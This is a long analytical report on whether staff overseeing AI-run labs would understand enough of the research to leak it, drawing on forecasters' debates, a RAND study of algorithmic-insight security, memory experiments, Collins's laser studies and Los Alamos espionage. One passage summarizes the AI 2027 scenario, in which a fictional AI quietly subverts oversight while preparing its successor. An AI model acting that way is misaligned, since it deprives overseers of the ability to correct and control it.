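# Whether staff of an AI-run lab would understand enough research to leak it

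## The question and what a leak can carry

In an AI-run lab, AI agents choose, run and write up most of the research, while people set goals, approve and review. (An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a code editor.) The leading AI companies were moving toward this arrangement in late 2026, and it is relevant to their long-standing problem of keeping research secret. Many secrets leak through researchers who take a job at a rival, talk too freely at a conference, or sell documents to a foreign intelligence service. But someone who only supervises research may not understand it well enough to pass on its main ideas.

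If staff understood too little of an AI-run lab's research to leak it, the lab would keep its ideas secret far better than a human-run one, and a company or country that got ahead in AI would find it easier to stay ahead. But a person can leak some of what a lab owns without understanding any of it. The clearest example is model weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model. Anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. Data and code can also be copied without loss. It is less clear whether this is true of algorithmic insights, which are techniques, methods or design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build or run.

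In this report, an overseer is a member of staff who approves, reviews or directs research that AI agents carry out. The carrier is the person who takes information out of the lab, in memory, in a file or in a recording. The recipient is the rival company or state that gets the information and tries to use it.

### How close the companies were in late 2026

By 2026, AI was writing most new code at Anthropic and Google. Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, according to an amended stock-market prospectus summarized in Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026). Daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 average. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of the company's new code by April 2026, up from 50% the previous fall, and that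 engineers approved it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* reports that Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review. Anthropic concedes that lines of code are a poor measure of productivity and almost certainly overstate the gain.

Research is harder to measure than code. In its August 2026 Risk Report, which the investors' site Webull covered, Anthropic judged that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident in this judgment than before because its most concrete tests no longer detected improvements in the models. By November, it was telling investors that it might very soon meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated" progress due to AI. This was an expectation about future models.

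Europa Press reported that Anthropic also told investors it did not expect to be able to let Claude build successive generations of models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. This makes it less likely that a lab's staff would know nothing about the research. An overseer who understands enough to catch a dangerous design presumably understands something a rival would want to know.

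OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, the stage that shapes a model's behavior after the main training run, and had saved researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that the 81-page technical document OpenAI published with the models does not mention this contribution. In a more striking demonstration from Anthropic in April 2026, nine Claude agents worked in parallel on an AI safety problem, proposing hypotheses, running experiments and sharing results in a common forum. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, the agents closed 97% of a performance gap in 800 combined hours, for about $18,000 of computing, after two human researchers had closed 23% of it in a week.

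However, a performance gap is a number, and agents are good at pushing numbers up. Kirgis and colleagues tested how agents do when no number defines success. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but not yet made public. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model for tables has drifted beyond what the model can handle. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 of model usage, computing time for experiments and full access to the web. The papers' authors then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

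The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and nobody stepped in except over logistics. Both papers still failed, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents had started from hypotheses close to the authors' own, but dropped them after small, weak tests, and gave up their most ambitious targets within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticized the research design, the agents added caveats. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol went similarly.

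Two papers are a small sample, the graders knew that AI had written what they were grading, and stronger models have come out since. Kirgis and colleagues also say it is unclear to them whether progress at the leading companies comes mainly from open-ended research or from improving well-specified scores. If it depends mostly on improving scores, AI-run labs may be nearer than the two rejections suggest.

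The detail most relevant to leaks is how hard the agents' papers were to understand. The team found the first versions so inscrutable that it asked for a more accessible rewrite. Even after that, Viet Nguyen, an author of the original paper on tables, found it "impossible to quickly distill what is noise and what is important". Another grader, David Africa, complained that the hedging often obscured what the agents had done and found. Both had spent months on the same questions. An overseer who has to review the output of many agents, on questions somebody else chose, would probably understand less of it. But bad research is hard to follow partly because it is bad, so good research by AI might be easier to follow.

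### The argument that leaks would nearly stop

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, made the case in 2025 in an exchange with Tom Davidson of the research organization Forethought. Davidson had asked whether the country that leads in AI could outgrow the rest of the world economically, and had named copying as the main obstacle. The Chinese company DeepSeek, for instance, had built its R1 model by copying American training techniques and improving on them. Kokotajlo replied that copying would not keep up, and part of the reply concerned leaks:

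1. One country gets substantially ahead, perhaps by a few months, in an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems do AI research and so speed up their own improvement.
2. As AI systems take over the research, the number of humans who hold the sensitive knowledge drops to zero.
3. The number of human spies drops to zero too, since nobody can plant a human spy in a workforce of AIs in a datacenter.
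4. Stopping the AIs from leaking is not hard, whereas stopping a whole industry of people is.
5. Breaking in over the network gets much harder as well, because the leader's AI is better than the attacker's.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that no human still holds the knowledge. In a laboratory without people, that is true by definition. In an AI-run lab with human overseers, the argument needs two further assumptions. One is that people who don't do the research don't know it, although somebody has to tell them what they are approving. The other is that people who don't know the research can't leak it, which is false for anything in a file. Kokotajlo's confidence about the AIs is also open to question, since an overseer can ask an agent to explain a result in plain words and then photograph the explanation.

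Davidson agreed that spying would fall once AI replaced the staff, and that hacking would fall too. But he guessed that spies and hackers account for only a small part of how technology spreads, and that selling and publishing matter more. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model that reasons at length before it answers, it published a graph showing that performance rose with the computing spent on each answer. Davidson thought the announcement alone made such models much easier to reproduce. He allowed that spies might matter more in AI than in other fields. If he is right about the proportions, keeping a lab's staff ignorant would prevent only a small part of the spread. The proportions could shift, though, if labs published less. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes a scenario in which the leading companies "go quiet" early on and hoard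 what they find, which would leave their rivals with more need of leaks.

Kokotajlo's second argument, which goes back to that 2019 essay, is that if technical progress runs 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, leaking and spying will not speed up to match, because the people and institutions involved are still human. If progress runs *s* times faster than normal, and a secret takes *d* years to get from the lab to a working copy, then the copy is *s* × *d* ordinary years out of date on the day it works. At a hundred times normal speed, a half-year delay leaves the copy the equivalent of fifty years out of date. Kokotajlo wrote in 2019 that he was not particularly confident about the rate of leaks and would love to see someone study it in depth.

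This argument does not depend on what anyone understands. A stolen file goes stale as fast as a remembered idea.

Davidson answered that the recipients will have AI too. He asked why AI should speed up invention from scratch more than it speeds up copying, since a copier starts with clues that the inventor lacked. Kokotajlo conceded that if the recipients' AI is about as good as the leader's, copying might speed up almost as much as progress itself. But he had in mind a recipient some months behind, who would copy faster than unaided humans but more slowly than the leader invents. Davidson then roughly estimated that in a very fast intelligence explosion, a six-month lead would mean a thousand times more researchers, who would also be much smarter and think four times faster. He accepted that copying could well be too slow to keep up with that, at least until the explosion slowed down and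 the others caught up. By the end, they disagreed less about leaks than about how large a lead anyone would have, and for how long.

A recipient with good AI may also need less information from a leaker. Human engineers might need the full method to reproduce a result that a capable AI system could reproduce from one sentence about which approach worked. So the same advances in AI that leave a lab's staff knowing less about its research may let a recipient do more with the little they know.

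*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, turns the argument into a story. A fictional company, OpenBrain, becomes a corporation of AIs under a shrinking number of human managers, who are increasingly sidelined but still present. Each generation of its AI is harder to supervise than the last, and one of them, Agent-4, quietly begins to subvert oversight while preparing to shape its successor. The scenario is a forecast, partly by the same person who made the argument, so it illustrates the argument but adds no evidence for it.

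### What an algorithmic insight is and how it gets out

In 2024 the prominent worry was about stolen weights. According to *Summary of Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, warned in his essay series *Situational Awareness* that American work on AI safety would be mostly irrelevant if other actors stole the weights of a human-level AI system. RAND, an American policy research organization, published a study of how to guard weights that same year, and two years later it turned to ideas.

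*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), the second RAND study, defines the insights as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve the efficiency, performance or deployability of AI systems. The definition excludes weights, raw datasets and anything already public. The insights fall into three categories. Training insights concern what a developer trains and how: the model's architecture, the choice and cleaning of data, and the laws that relate a model's size to its performance. Post-training insights improve a model after its main training run, usually at low cost. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's preferences between answers to steer the model. Inference insights make a finished model cheaper, faster or more capable in use.

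All this is worth a lot of money. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance, a roughly threefold gain in efficiency each year.

The table lists the four properties that determine how easily an insight leaks, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe them. The right-hand column is an inference from the definition of an AI-run lab, not their finding.

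| Property | An insight leaks more easily when | Likely effect of an AI-run lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity and size | it fits in a few sentences or lines of code | little for a short idea; a long one gets harder to remember |
| Access | many employees work with it | fewer people need it for their jobs |
| Medium and location | it sits in chats, slides, laptops and heads | more of it sits in agents' code, logs and reports, less in heads |
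| Observability | outsiders can infer it from how the model behaves | none |

An insight's value to a thief also depends on its transferability and its shelf life. Transferability is how well it works on other models and hardware. Shelf life is the time until something better replaces it or somebody else finds it independently. Kokotajlo's argument about speed is in effect a claim that shelf lives will shrink toward zero.

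Much of the RAND study rests on a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025. Twenty experts in security engineering and in AI research, safety, hardware and software took part, ten in person and ten in their own time. Beforehand, they rated how capable different attackers are and how well different levels of protection hold up. The RAND team then compared the strength of each attack with that of the defense, and adjusted its proposed security levels where the two did not match. The experts worried most about human intelligence work, such as bribery, planted job candidates and coaxing secrets out of people, but they also worried about employees who simply talk.

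The most important finding here is that an insight's value does not seem to depend on its size. Some insights are too large for anyone to memorize, such as a custom training pipeline of tens of thousands of lines of code, but some of the most valuable are tiny. The experts' example was the attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, which could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Its core idea is to let the model weigh every word in a text against every other instead of reading strictly in order, and a competent recipient could have done a good deal with that one sentence. These are expert judgments, not counts of actual leaks, though the example is persuasive.

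That weakens the case that staff who don't understand the research can't leak it, because a person can repeat a one-sentence result without being able to derive it. But they do need to know which result to repeat. An AI-run lab might try thousands of ideas in a month, and the valuable information would be which one worked. Researchers who did the work themselves would already know this. An overseer would know it only if the reports made it clear, or if the job included deciding which results go into the next model, as it well might.

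The argument is stronger for tacit knowledge, the know-how that people use without being able to state it fully and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list experts' minds among the places where an insight can be stored. In an AI-run lab, the agents get the practice, so the staff never acquire the know-how a rival would hope to gain by hiring them.

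Security practice already tries to limit how much staff know. Compartmentalization means dividing secret work so that each person sees only the part needed for the job, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make it the central principle for protecting insights. Their example is an imaginary company whose training team has found a recipe that needs far less computing than competitors use. Dr. Chen, who works on data, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the mix of training data. With no rules, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of employees can read. At the second of RAND's five security levels, the head of the training team sends her a summary of how efficiency varies with the data but withholds the recipe. At the third, the two teams have codewords and separate confidentiality agreements, and the summary goes through a monitored channel. At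 the fifth, the teams work in separate sealed buildings, and she does not know who the other researchers are.

An AI-run lab would have some of this separation by default, since agents can do the work without any employee seeing the details. But Dr. Chen learns a consequence of the recipe without the recipe, whereas an overseer who approves a project is likely to learn the main idea without the details, and the main idea is easy to pass on in conversation. Overseers also tend to look across projects, which RAND's strictest level forbids for anyone in the most sensitive compartments. The agents may also undo the separation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that coding assistants and research tools with broad access could show people material they have no clearance for.

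### Why memory depends on understanding

Someone leaking research without a file or a recording has to rely on memory, and people remember what they can make sense of. The classic evidence comes from William Chase and Herbert Simon's *Perception in Chess* (1973), which tested a master, a good amateur and a beginner. Each looked at a chess position for five seconds and then rebuilt it from memory on an empty board. For positions from the middle of real games, with about two dozen pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly after one look, the amateur about 8 and the beginner about 4. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three players got only a few right and the master's advantage vanished.

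So the master did not have a better memory in general. Chase and Simon timed the gaps between placements and found that the pieces went down in bursts, and that pieces within a burst tended to defend each other or form a common pattern around a castled king. The master remembered about as many items as anyone else, but each item was a familiar group of pieces.

The result for random boards was slightly too simple. Fernand Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of Rapidly Presented Random Chess Positions Is a Function of Skill*, reviewed later experiments in which players saw each board for three to ten seconds. Strong players generally kept some advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one than on real positions. Even a random board contains a few familiar patterns by chance, and players who know more patterns will spot more of them.

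Programmers behave in a similar way. Katherine McKeithen, Judith Reitman and colleagues (1981), in *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, had beginners, intermediates and experts repeatedly study a short program and write down what they remembered. Some saw the lines in their proper order and others saw them scrambled. The experts recalled far more than the beginners when the program was in order, but had no such advantage when it was scrambled. In a second experiment, the participants memorized the special words of a programming language. Beginners tended to group the words by their everyday English associations, and experts by what the words do in a program.

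Overseers at an AI company know many patterns from human research. How much AI research they could leak depends on whether they recognize those patterns in it, which may vary from one insight to the next. The two graders in the study by Kirgis and colleagues recognized the agents' starting hypotheses as close to their own, but then got lost in the write-ups. Someone with that level of understanding could probably repeat the hypotheses and not much else.

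The experiments are also limited as evidence about leaks because they measure exact recall after seconds or minutes of study. An overseer may spend months on a project and can leave unimportant details out of a leak. Someone who remembers a training configuration poorly may still have a good memory of what it was for.

### What to ask of each case

Nobody has yet observed a leak from an AI-run lab, so the available cases come from other settings, from laser builders in the 1970s to AI companies in 2026. We can compare them only if we ask the same questions about each.

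A person who leaks research may understand none of it, the whole design, or something in between, such as what worked but not why.

How much a leaker needs to understand depends on the form in which the information leaves the lab. Someone who repeats a remark from memory loses whatever they didn't understand. A drawing, file or recording preserves those details, so someone who doesn't understand it may leak as much as an expert would, provided they take the right one.

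A thief can run stolen weights at once, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a training recipe is worth little, except to sell, to someone without the computers, data and engineers to use it. A recipient that has all of these and strong AI agents might need only a hint of the recipe.

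## Laser builders in the 1970s: intermediaries who had not built the device

In the early 1970s, physicists who tried to build a new kind of laser from published descriptions kept failing. The sociologist Harry Collins visited their laboratories to find out what the successful builders had learned, and from whom. In *The TEA Set* (1974), he traces how the skill spread from a single source.

The device was the TEA laser, short for transversely excited atmospheric pressure carbon dioxide laser. Laboratories wanted to run gas lasers at higher pressure to get more power, but at higher pressure the electric discharge that energizes the gas tends to collapse into an arc instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence research laboratory, which Collins calls Origin, avoided this by sending pulses across the tube that were too short for an arc to form. Origin first ran the laser in early 1968 and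 kept it secret until announcing it in early 1970.

This laser made for a clean test. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, mostly for mirrors and instruments that a laser laboratory would own anyway, and several of the lasers could fit in one room. Someone who had built the simplest version before could build another in a few days. Collins found no sign of military or commercial secrecy about the design in Britain. Success was also obvious, because the beam of a working laser made concrete smoke, as Collins recalls in *My Eureka Moment* (2010). Collins had no such check when studying gravitational-wave detectors, because the physicists disagreed about whether there was anything to detect. AI training is closer to the laser, because a recipient can usually tell whether a stolen method makes its own training cheaper.

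In the summer of 1971, Collins found seven British laboratories that had built or were building the laser, by asking each one for the names of others. He also sent a questionnaire to every physics department, checked grant applications and searched citations, but found no more. Five were university departments, one was a defence laboratory and one belonged to another part of government. Collins interviewed their members at length, usually with a tour of the apparatus, and later interviewed at the five North American laboratories from which the technique had reached Britain.

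### Who could teach it

Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even counting preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. Authors were partly responsible. A member of Origin said that an article always gives enough to show you have done the thing, but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Still, people with good instructions failed too. Some followed the published circuit diagram, ordered parts by the manufacturers' numbers and ended up with something that looked like a TEA laser but would not lase. One British group built what seemed to be an exact copy of a working laser, couldn't explain why theirs didn't work, and gave up.

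The laboratories that succeeded had learned from a laboratory that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Four of the twelve transfers of know-how that Collins mapped involved somebody moving for a longer stay. Even with this contact, a laboratory often failed again after a visit and then arranged another visit.

Every laboratory that taught others had its own working laser. Collins concluded that a "middle man" had to be "himself practised in the skill". He adds in a footnote that interviewees twice described trying and failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser.

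This finding is the most relevant to an AI-run lab, but the evidence for it is thin. It consists of two second-hand accounts of failure, in a field where people who learned from real builders often failed at first too. Every successful teacher had a working laser, which supports the finding, but people looking for help would naturally go to someone whose laser worked. The laser later became one of three case studies in Collins's *Changing Order* (1985), a book about why repeating an experiment settles less than people suppose.

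Some of the failures also had a simpler cause, which was competition between British university laboratories. Several answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing, so visitors who didn't know what to ask left without the information they needed. A willing leaker would volunteer it, so the study probably overstates how hard it is to pass on a secret deliberately.

The successful builders did not understand the laser very well either. One had four contradictory theories of how the improved version worked. People were useful as teachers because they had practice with a working device, which they could get without being able to explain it correctly. By the same reasoning, an overseer might follow an AI agent's explanation of a method perfectly and still be unable to help a rival make it work.

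### The lead that was too long

The best-known detail of the study is the length of a wire. The laser stored its charge in a capacitor about the size of a car battery and released it through a lead to the upper of two electrodes. A circuit diagram shows this lead as a line, but doesn't show how long the lead should be. So a builder working from the diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, the natural place for it, and ran a lead up to the electrode. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), Collins explains that this failed because the lead was too long and its inductance too high.

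Inductance is a circuit's opposition to sudden changes in current, and a longer wire has more of it. The time a capacitor takes to discharge is proportional to √(*LC*), where *L* is the inductance and *C* is the capacitance, so quadrupling the inductance doubles the length of the pulse. This laser needed pulses too short for an arc to form.

Builders who had visited a working laboratory hung the capacitor upside down in a metal frame just above the electrode, as their hosts did. The arrangement looked needlessly elaborate, but it kept the lead short. Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, point out that a visitor could copy the frame without anyone thinking about inductance, although whoever first hung a capacitor that way probably had thought about it. Builders only later came to describe the difference in terms of inductance.

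In a similar example from the 1974 paper, a scientist at Origin realized that another laboratory's laser worked because of the inductance of its transformer, a part that everyone then thought insignificant. The scientist noticed this only because of previous experience.

Informants could also stress a detail that did not matter. One source laboratory shared the equations for its curved electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that took this seriously found the electrodes impossible to make. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly to shape from templates, an American one had used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that contact between the laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000. The people who gave this misleading advice had built the laser themselves. An overseer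 who only repeats the points stressed in an agent's report is at least as likely to lead a rival to focus on the wrong detail.

### Sapphire, silk and pork fat

A later study showed how long such a gap can last. Physicists planning gravitational-wave detectors wanted mirrors made of a material that rings for a very long time when struck, a property measured by the quality factor, or Q. For about 20 years, Vladimir Braginsky's group at Moscow State University had reported values of up to 400 million for sapphire at room temperature, but until the summer of 1999, no one outside Moscow had measured more than about 50 million. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, blames missing tacit knowledge for at least part of the delay.

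The experimenter hangs a small sapphire cylinder from a loop of thread in a vacuum, sets it vibrating and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. Energy also escapes into the thread, the clamp and the remaining air, and each of these losses makes the crystal look worse than it is.

In 1998, members of a Glasgow University group spent a week in Moscow, and then a Moscow scientist spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. The scientist left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried 20 ways of hanging it over three weeks without a reading above 20 million. When they wrote to ask why, he checked the Moscow notebooks and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. He came back in the summer of 1999 with another piece, and after another week they measured more than 100 million.

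Much of what they learned was mundane. They replaced steel piano wire with fine Chinese silk, hung the crystal on a much shorter thread, and pumped out the air for half as long on trial runs so they could do more. They also learned to grease the thread with lard or by running it behind an ear. Only some people's skin grease worked, so the laboratory notebook recorded whose was on which thread. Above all, they learned to be patient. They used to accept a figure after a morning of similar readings, whereas the Moscow scientist would keep making tiny adjustments for days.

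Some of these details were already in print, but without showing how much they mattered. A book by Braginsky and two colleagues, published in English in 1985, noted that a fatty film such as pork fat was important where the thread touched the crystal. It also had a drawing of a crystal on a very short thread, but a reader could easily take the drawing as schematic.

The delay had other causes too. Western physicists had few ties with Russian laboratories, some distrusted the results, and the Moscow group let people think its crystals might have been specially developed for the military. In July 1999, an Australian group briefly reported repeating the Russian result independently, using tungsten wire, so personal contact was not strictly necessary.

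Collins uses "tacit knowledge" broadly, to include know-how that scientists could write down but haven't. He divides it into five kinds. The last column of the table is an inference about AI-run labs and not part of his study.

| Kind | What it is | In an AI-run lab |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concealed | tricks that people keep back, or that a journal has no room for | agents' files have room for them, though access rules may hide them |
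| Mismatched salience | the teacher doesn't see what needs saying and the learner doesn't know what to ask | likely to get worse, since long logs bury the step that matters |
| Ostensive | things people can point to or feel but not describe | rare in code, though reading a training curve may be an example |
| Unrecognized | steps people do correctly without knowing that they matter | present in the code, but missing from any summary |
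| Uncognizable | abilities that people have without knowing how, such as speaking grammatically | in the agents' weights |

### Is an overseer a middle man?

An overseer who has read the reports and approved the experiments, but has never run one, is like the intermediaries who had all the details of the laser but could not teach anyone to build it. If the comparison holds, a rival that hired the overseer would learn what the lab had done but still struggle to repeat it.

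But an intermediary can know a lot. After years of talking with gravitational-wave physicists, Collins could follow and discuss their field without being able to do the work. He calls this interactional expertise, and compares it to the knowledge of the high-energy physicists who managed the big gravitational-wave projects. Overseers who question their agents every day might acquire something similar. They could then tell a rival which lines of research had succeeded, even if they couldn't reproduce the results themselves.

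Collins argues that anyone repeating a difficult result needs to know that it is real and how hard it is, because otherwise they will give up too early. A physicist who had built helium-neon lasers for staff projects said that nobody would believe they could work without having been told, but "once you know it will go you can do it". An overseer can tell a rival in one sentence that a result is real. The rival would have to decide whether to believe it, and unlike the Moscow scientist, an overseer has no skill at the bench to earn its trust. But a rival with its own agents might simply test the idea.

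A larger difference is that copied software runs as is. In *Knowing Machines*, a collection of essays on technology, MacKenzie distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can store and copy in documents or computer files, from tacit knowledge, which they cannot transfer entirely this way. A circuit diagram left out the position of the capacitor, but a training program has to include the equivalent details because the computer needs a value for every setting, even the ones nobody thinks about. Someone who copies the whole program gets those details too, as does the recipient who runs it. Collins lists this kind of "turnkey" packaging among the ways a craft becomes routine.

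A copied program works as intended only if the recipient's setup is similar enough to the original. A recipient with different chips, fewer chips or different data has to change the program, and then needs to know which settings matter. Designers in nuclear weapons laboratories relied on their own judgment even when using programs of up to a million lines.

### What stays tacit in training large models

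Nobody seems to have traced how the know-how of training large models spreads between laboratories, as Collins did for the laser, so any list of what remains tacit is partly guesswork. It probably includes knowing when a training run that looks unhealthy will recover and when to go back to an earlier saved copy, judging whether an improvement found on a small model will hold on a large one, and knowing how long to persist with an idea that fails at first. This last skill is much like what the Glasgow group called patience. The agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested lacked it and gave up on their hypotheses too soon. As long as people are better at this than agents, a rival can gain that skill by hiring them.

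AI agents write down far more than laboratory scientists did. A log can hold every command, setting and failed run. Collins wanted experimenters to report how many attempts they had needed to get a result and how many they still needed, and complained that the conventions of scientific writing left this out. An agent's log can record it automatically. But the log is much more useful to a carrier who takes the file than to one who relies on memory. The pork fat example also suggests that a human reader could overlook the right line in the log. An AI reader might do better, and researchers have begun to measure how well agents can rebuild a training improvement from a written description.

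An agent's know-how is tacit in the sense that the agent may be good at spotting bugs or choosing experiments without being able to explain how, and its developers cannot read the skill off its weights. MacKenzie argues that people cannot transfer tacit knowledge impersonally because they cannot fully state it, but an AI's know-how can be transferred impersonally even if no one can state it. What the agent learned in training is in its weights, and what it picked up during a project is in its notes and logs, so both can leave the lab as files. An overseer could not carry this know-how out by memory, but someone with the right files could take all of it, which was never possible with a laser builder's know-how.

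Collins and Thorne would doubt that the agents have much of this know-how. They argue that new scientific knowledge forms in conversation within small groups of experts, that language models have no access to those conversations, and that models seem to get cleverer mainly because the human writing they draw on improves. The last claim is hard to reconcile with the nine Claude agents that far outdid two human researchers on an AI safety problem. The point about conversation may matter less in an AI-run lab, because the early exchanges there take place between agents in writing, and someone could copy them from a forum like the one the nine agents used.

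A recipient in 2026 can also replace some missing know-how with trial and error. The British group whose copy of the laser didn't work gave up, but a rival's AI agents could try a hundred variants of a small experiment overnight and might find a detail like the short lead without being told about it. Trial and error works less well for a full-scale training run, where each attempt can tie up thousands of chips for weeks and a mistake may not show until late.

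## Nuclear secrets: a physicist, a machinist and a set of drawings

Klaus Fuchs, Theodore Hall and David Greenglass worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, and gave the Soviet Union information about the project in 1944 and 1945. Fuchs and Hall were physicists and Greenglass was a machinist, so they understood the project to very different degrees. Unlike laser builders, who could visit a working laser, Soviet scientists couldn't visit Los Alamos to see what the spies had left out.

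### What each spy handed over

Fuchs, a refugee from Germany, came to the United States with the British team and first worked on enriching uranium. Carr (2020), in *Oscar Seborer*, a study of a fourth Los Alamos spy, explains that the laboratory gave its scientific staff wide access, while everyone else had access only to what their jobs required. Fuchs attended meetings across the laboratory's divisions and knew something about the work of all the major ones. In June 1945, a month before the first test, he gave the Soviets a sketch of the plutonium bomb with measurements and a detailed description, according to MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

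Even Fuchs's papers were garbled when they were retyped. In July 1944, officers in Moscow complained to their New York station that whoever was retyping them had garbled the most ordinary English words, though they admitted that his handwriting was hard to read. Vassiliev (2007) transcribed the complaint from the KGB archive in *Yellow Notebook No.1*.

Hall was 19 when he approached a war correspondent for a Russian-language newspaper in New York in October 1944. He explained how the bomb was supposed to work, then handed over a written report, because the journalist could not have remembered it all. "Show this to any physicist, and he will understand what it's about," he said. The journalist did make a mistake when he wrote his own account from memory, after his wife had taken the report out of the house. He recorded that the plants in Tennessee and Washington state were both making uranium-235,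 adding "at least I think so", but the Washington plant made plutonium.

Hall also told him that the principle of the bomb mattered least, since everyone knew it. He said the important thing was how the practical experiments were going, and he offered to report on them. An overseer in an AI-run lab would also know how experiments were going. Copying Hall's next set of notes required no knowledge of physics. In the spring of 1945, a friend wrote them out on a newspaper, using milk as invisible ink, and burned the original.

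Greenglass made molds for the explosive charges that surrounded the bomb's core. According to the Nuclear Museum, he passed on drawings of the molds and, in mid-1945, a crude sketch and twelve pages of notes on the bomb. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay on what this history implies for AI, notes that he also supplied a physical part of the bomb's triggering mechanism.

Greenglass could not answer scientific questions. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy's *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a study for the US Congress, describes a meeting at which a Soviet official asked him for a mathematical formula concerning the explosive charges, which he didn't have the training to supply. Moscow's first questions for him, in December 1944, had mostly been about the layout of the site and the names and jobs of the people there. When the courier who served both Fuchs and Greenglass later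 suggested seeing Greenglass again, his superior said it was not worth the trouble. After the war, the Soviets urged Greenglass to study science, presumably to make him more useful.

The committee ranked Greenglass last of the four spies it knew about, who did not yet include Hall. Carr calls Greenglass's information interesting but limited in scope. But the committee thought that Greenglass, a machinist, might have conveyed practical know-how about the molds that Fuchs, a physicist, did not have. This fits Collins's finding that people who had never built the laser could not teach others to build it.

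About 200,000 people worked on the American, British and Canadian atomic projects. The committee judged that only a few hundred could have given away anything sweeping, both because the work was compartmentalized and because the average employee "lacked the technical education to understand and convey the main secrets". The second reason is very close to the claim about AI-run labs, but its effect is hard to separate from that of compartmentalization, because the people who understood least had usually seen least as well. Greenglass had narrow access and little understanding, while Fuchs had wide access and deep understanding. An overseer at an AI-run lab may have wide access but little understanding, a combination that none of these three had.

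### What Soviet scientists did with it

An earlier leak shows that even a little information can be useful. In March 1942, a chemist at Columbia University told an acquaintance, on a walk to the subway, about a bomb that could destroy a whole city. The acquaintance scoffed, and the chemist, annoyed, said more than he meant to. The acquaintance, who had not finished a degree, wrote up the conversation as ten points. Several were wild, including claims that the bomb might melt buildings for hundreds of miles and that Germany was far ahead. According to Vassiliev, officers in Moscow judged that the report was accurate but exaggerated what the Americans had achieved. The report was useful because they knew what to ask next, and they sent back seven questions on subjects such as how the Americans separated uranium and how far the research had got.

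In all, the spies passed about 10,000 pages of technical material to the Soviet Union. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* points out that this is enough to convey detailed engineering, such as the design of machinery and plants, as well as basic ideas. Yuli Khariton, who led the design of the Soviet bomb, and a few trusted colleagues received Fuchs's documents in the second half of 1945. They were already working on their own design but decided that copying the American one was safer.

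To do that, they had to believe the documents. The leaders of the Soviet project feared that they might be disinformation from the FBI, and had reason to expect execution if the first test failed. The plutonium design was easier to believe because it came from two spies. Soviet intelligence also compared sources in August 1944, after an anonymous source delivered a secret document to its New York station. Officers in Moscow found that other sources' reports supported the document, and demanded to know who had brought it.

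A second source can be useful without understanding much. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought Greenglass was useful partly because he corroborated Fuchs. His sketch would have been a poor guide to building a bomb, but a physicist who already had Fuchs's description could check whether the two agreed. If two overseers each half-understood a result, a rival AI company might be able to compare their accounts in the same way.

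Even with the documents, the Soviet team took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the original took. Khariton said that Fuchs's information did not substantially reduce the experimental work, and that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do all the same calculations and experiments. He first asked for 70 people and ended up needing many times that number. Yet after the Cold War he also wrote that the whole Soviet people should be deeply grateful to Fuchs. Both statements can be true, because the team learned from the documents which approach led to a working bomb but still had to carry it out.

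Historians disagree about how much time this saved. The committee estimated in 1951 that the four spies it knew of had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months. David Holloway, who wrote a history of the Soviet bomb, thought the Soviet Union could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence, which implies a saving of two or three years. Michael Gordin doubts that the intelligence saved any time, because the Soviets checked, rechecked and adapted everything they received, but he accepts that it spared them a lot of uncertainty. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* leans toward Holloway's view because checking a design is normally easier than producing one, but treats his figure as a subjective guess. A saving of around two years seems plausible, mainly because the Soviets could concentrate on one design they knew had worked.

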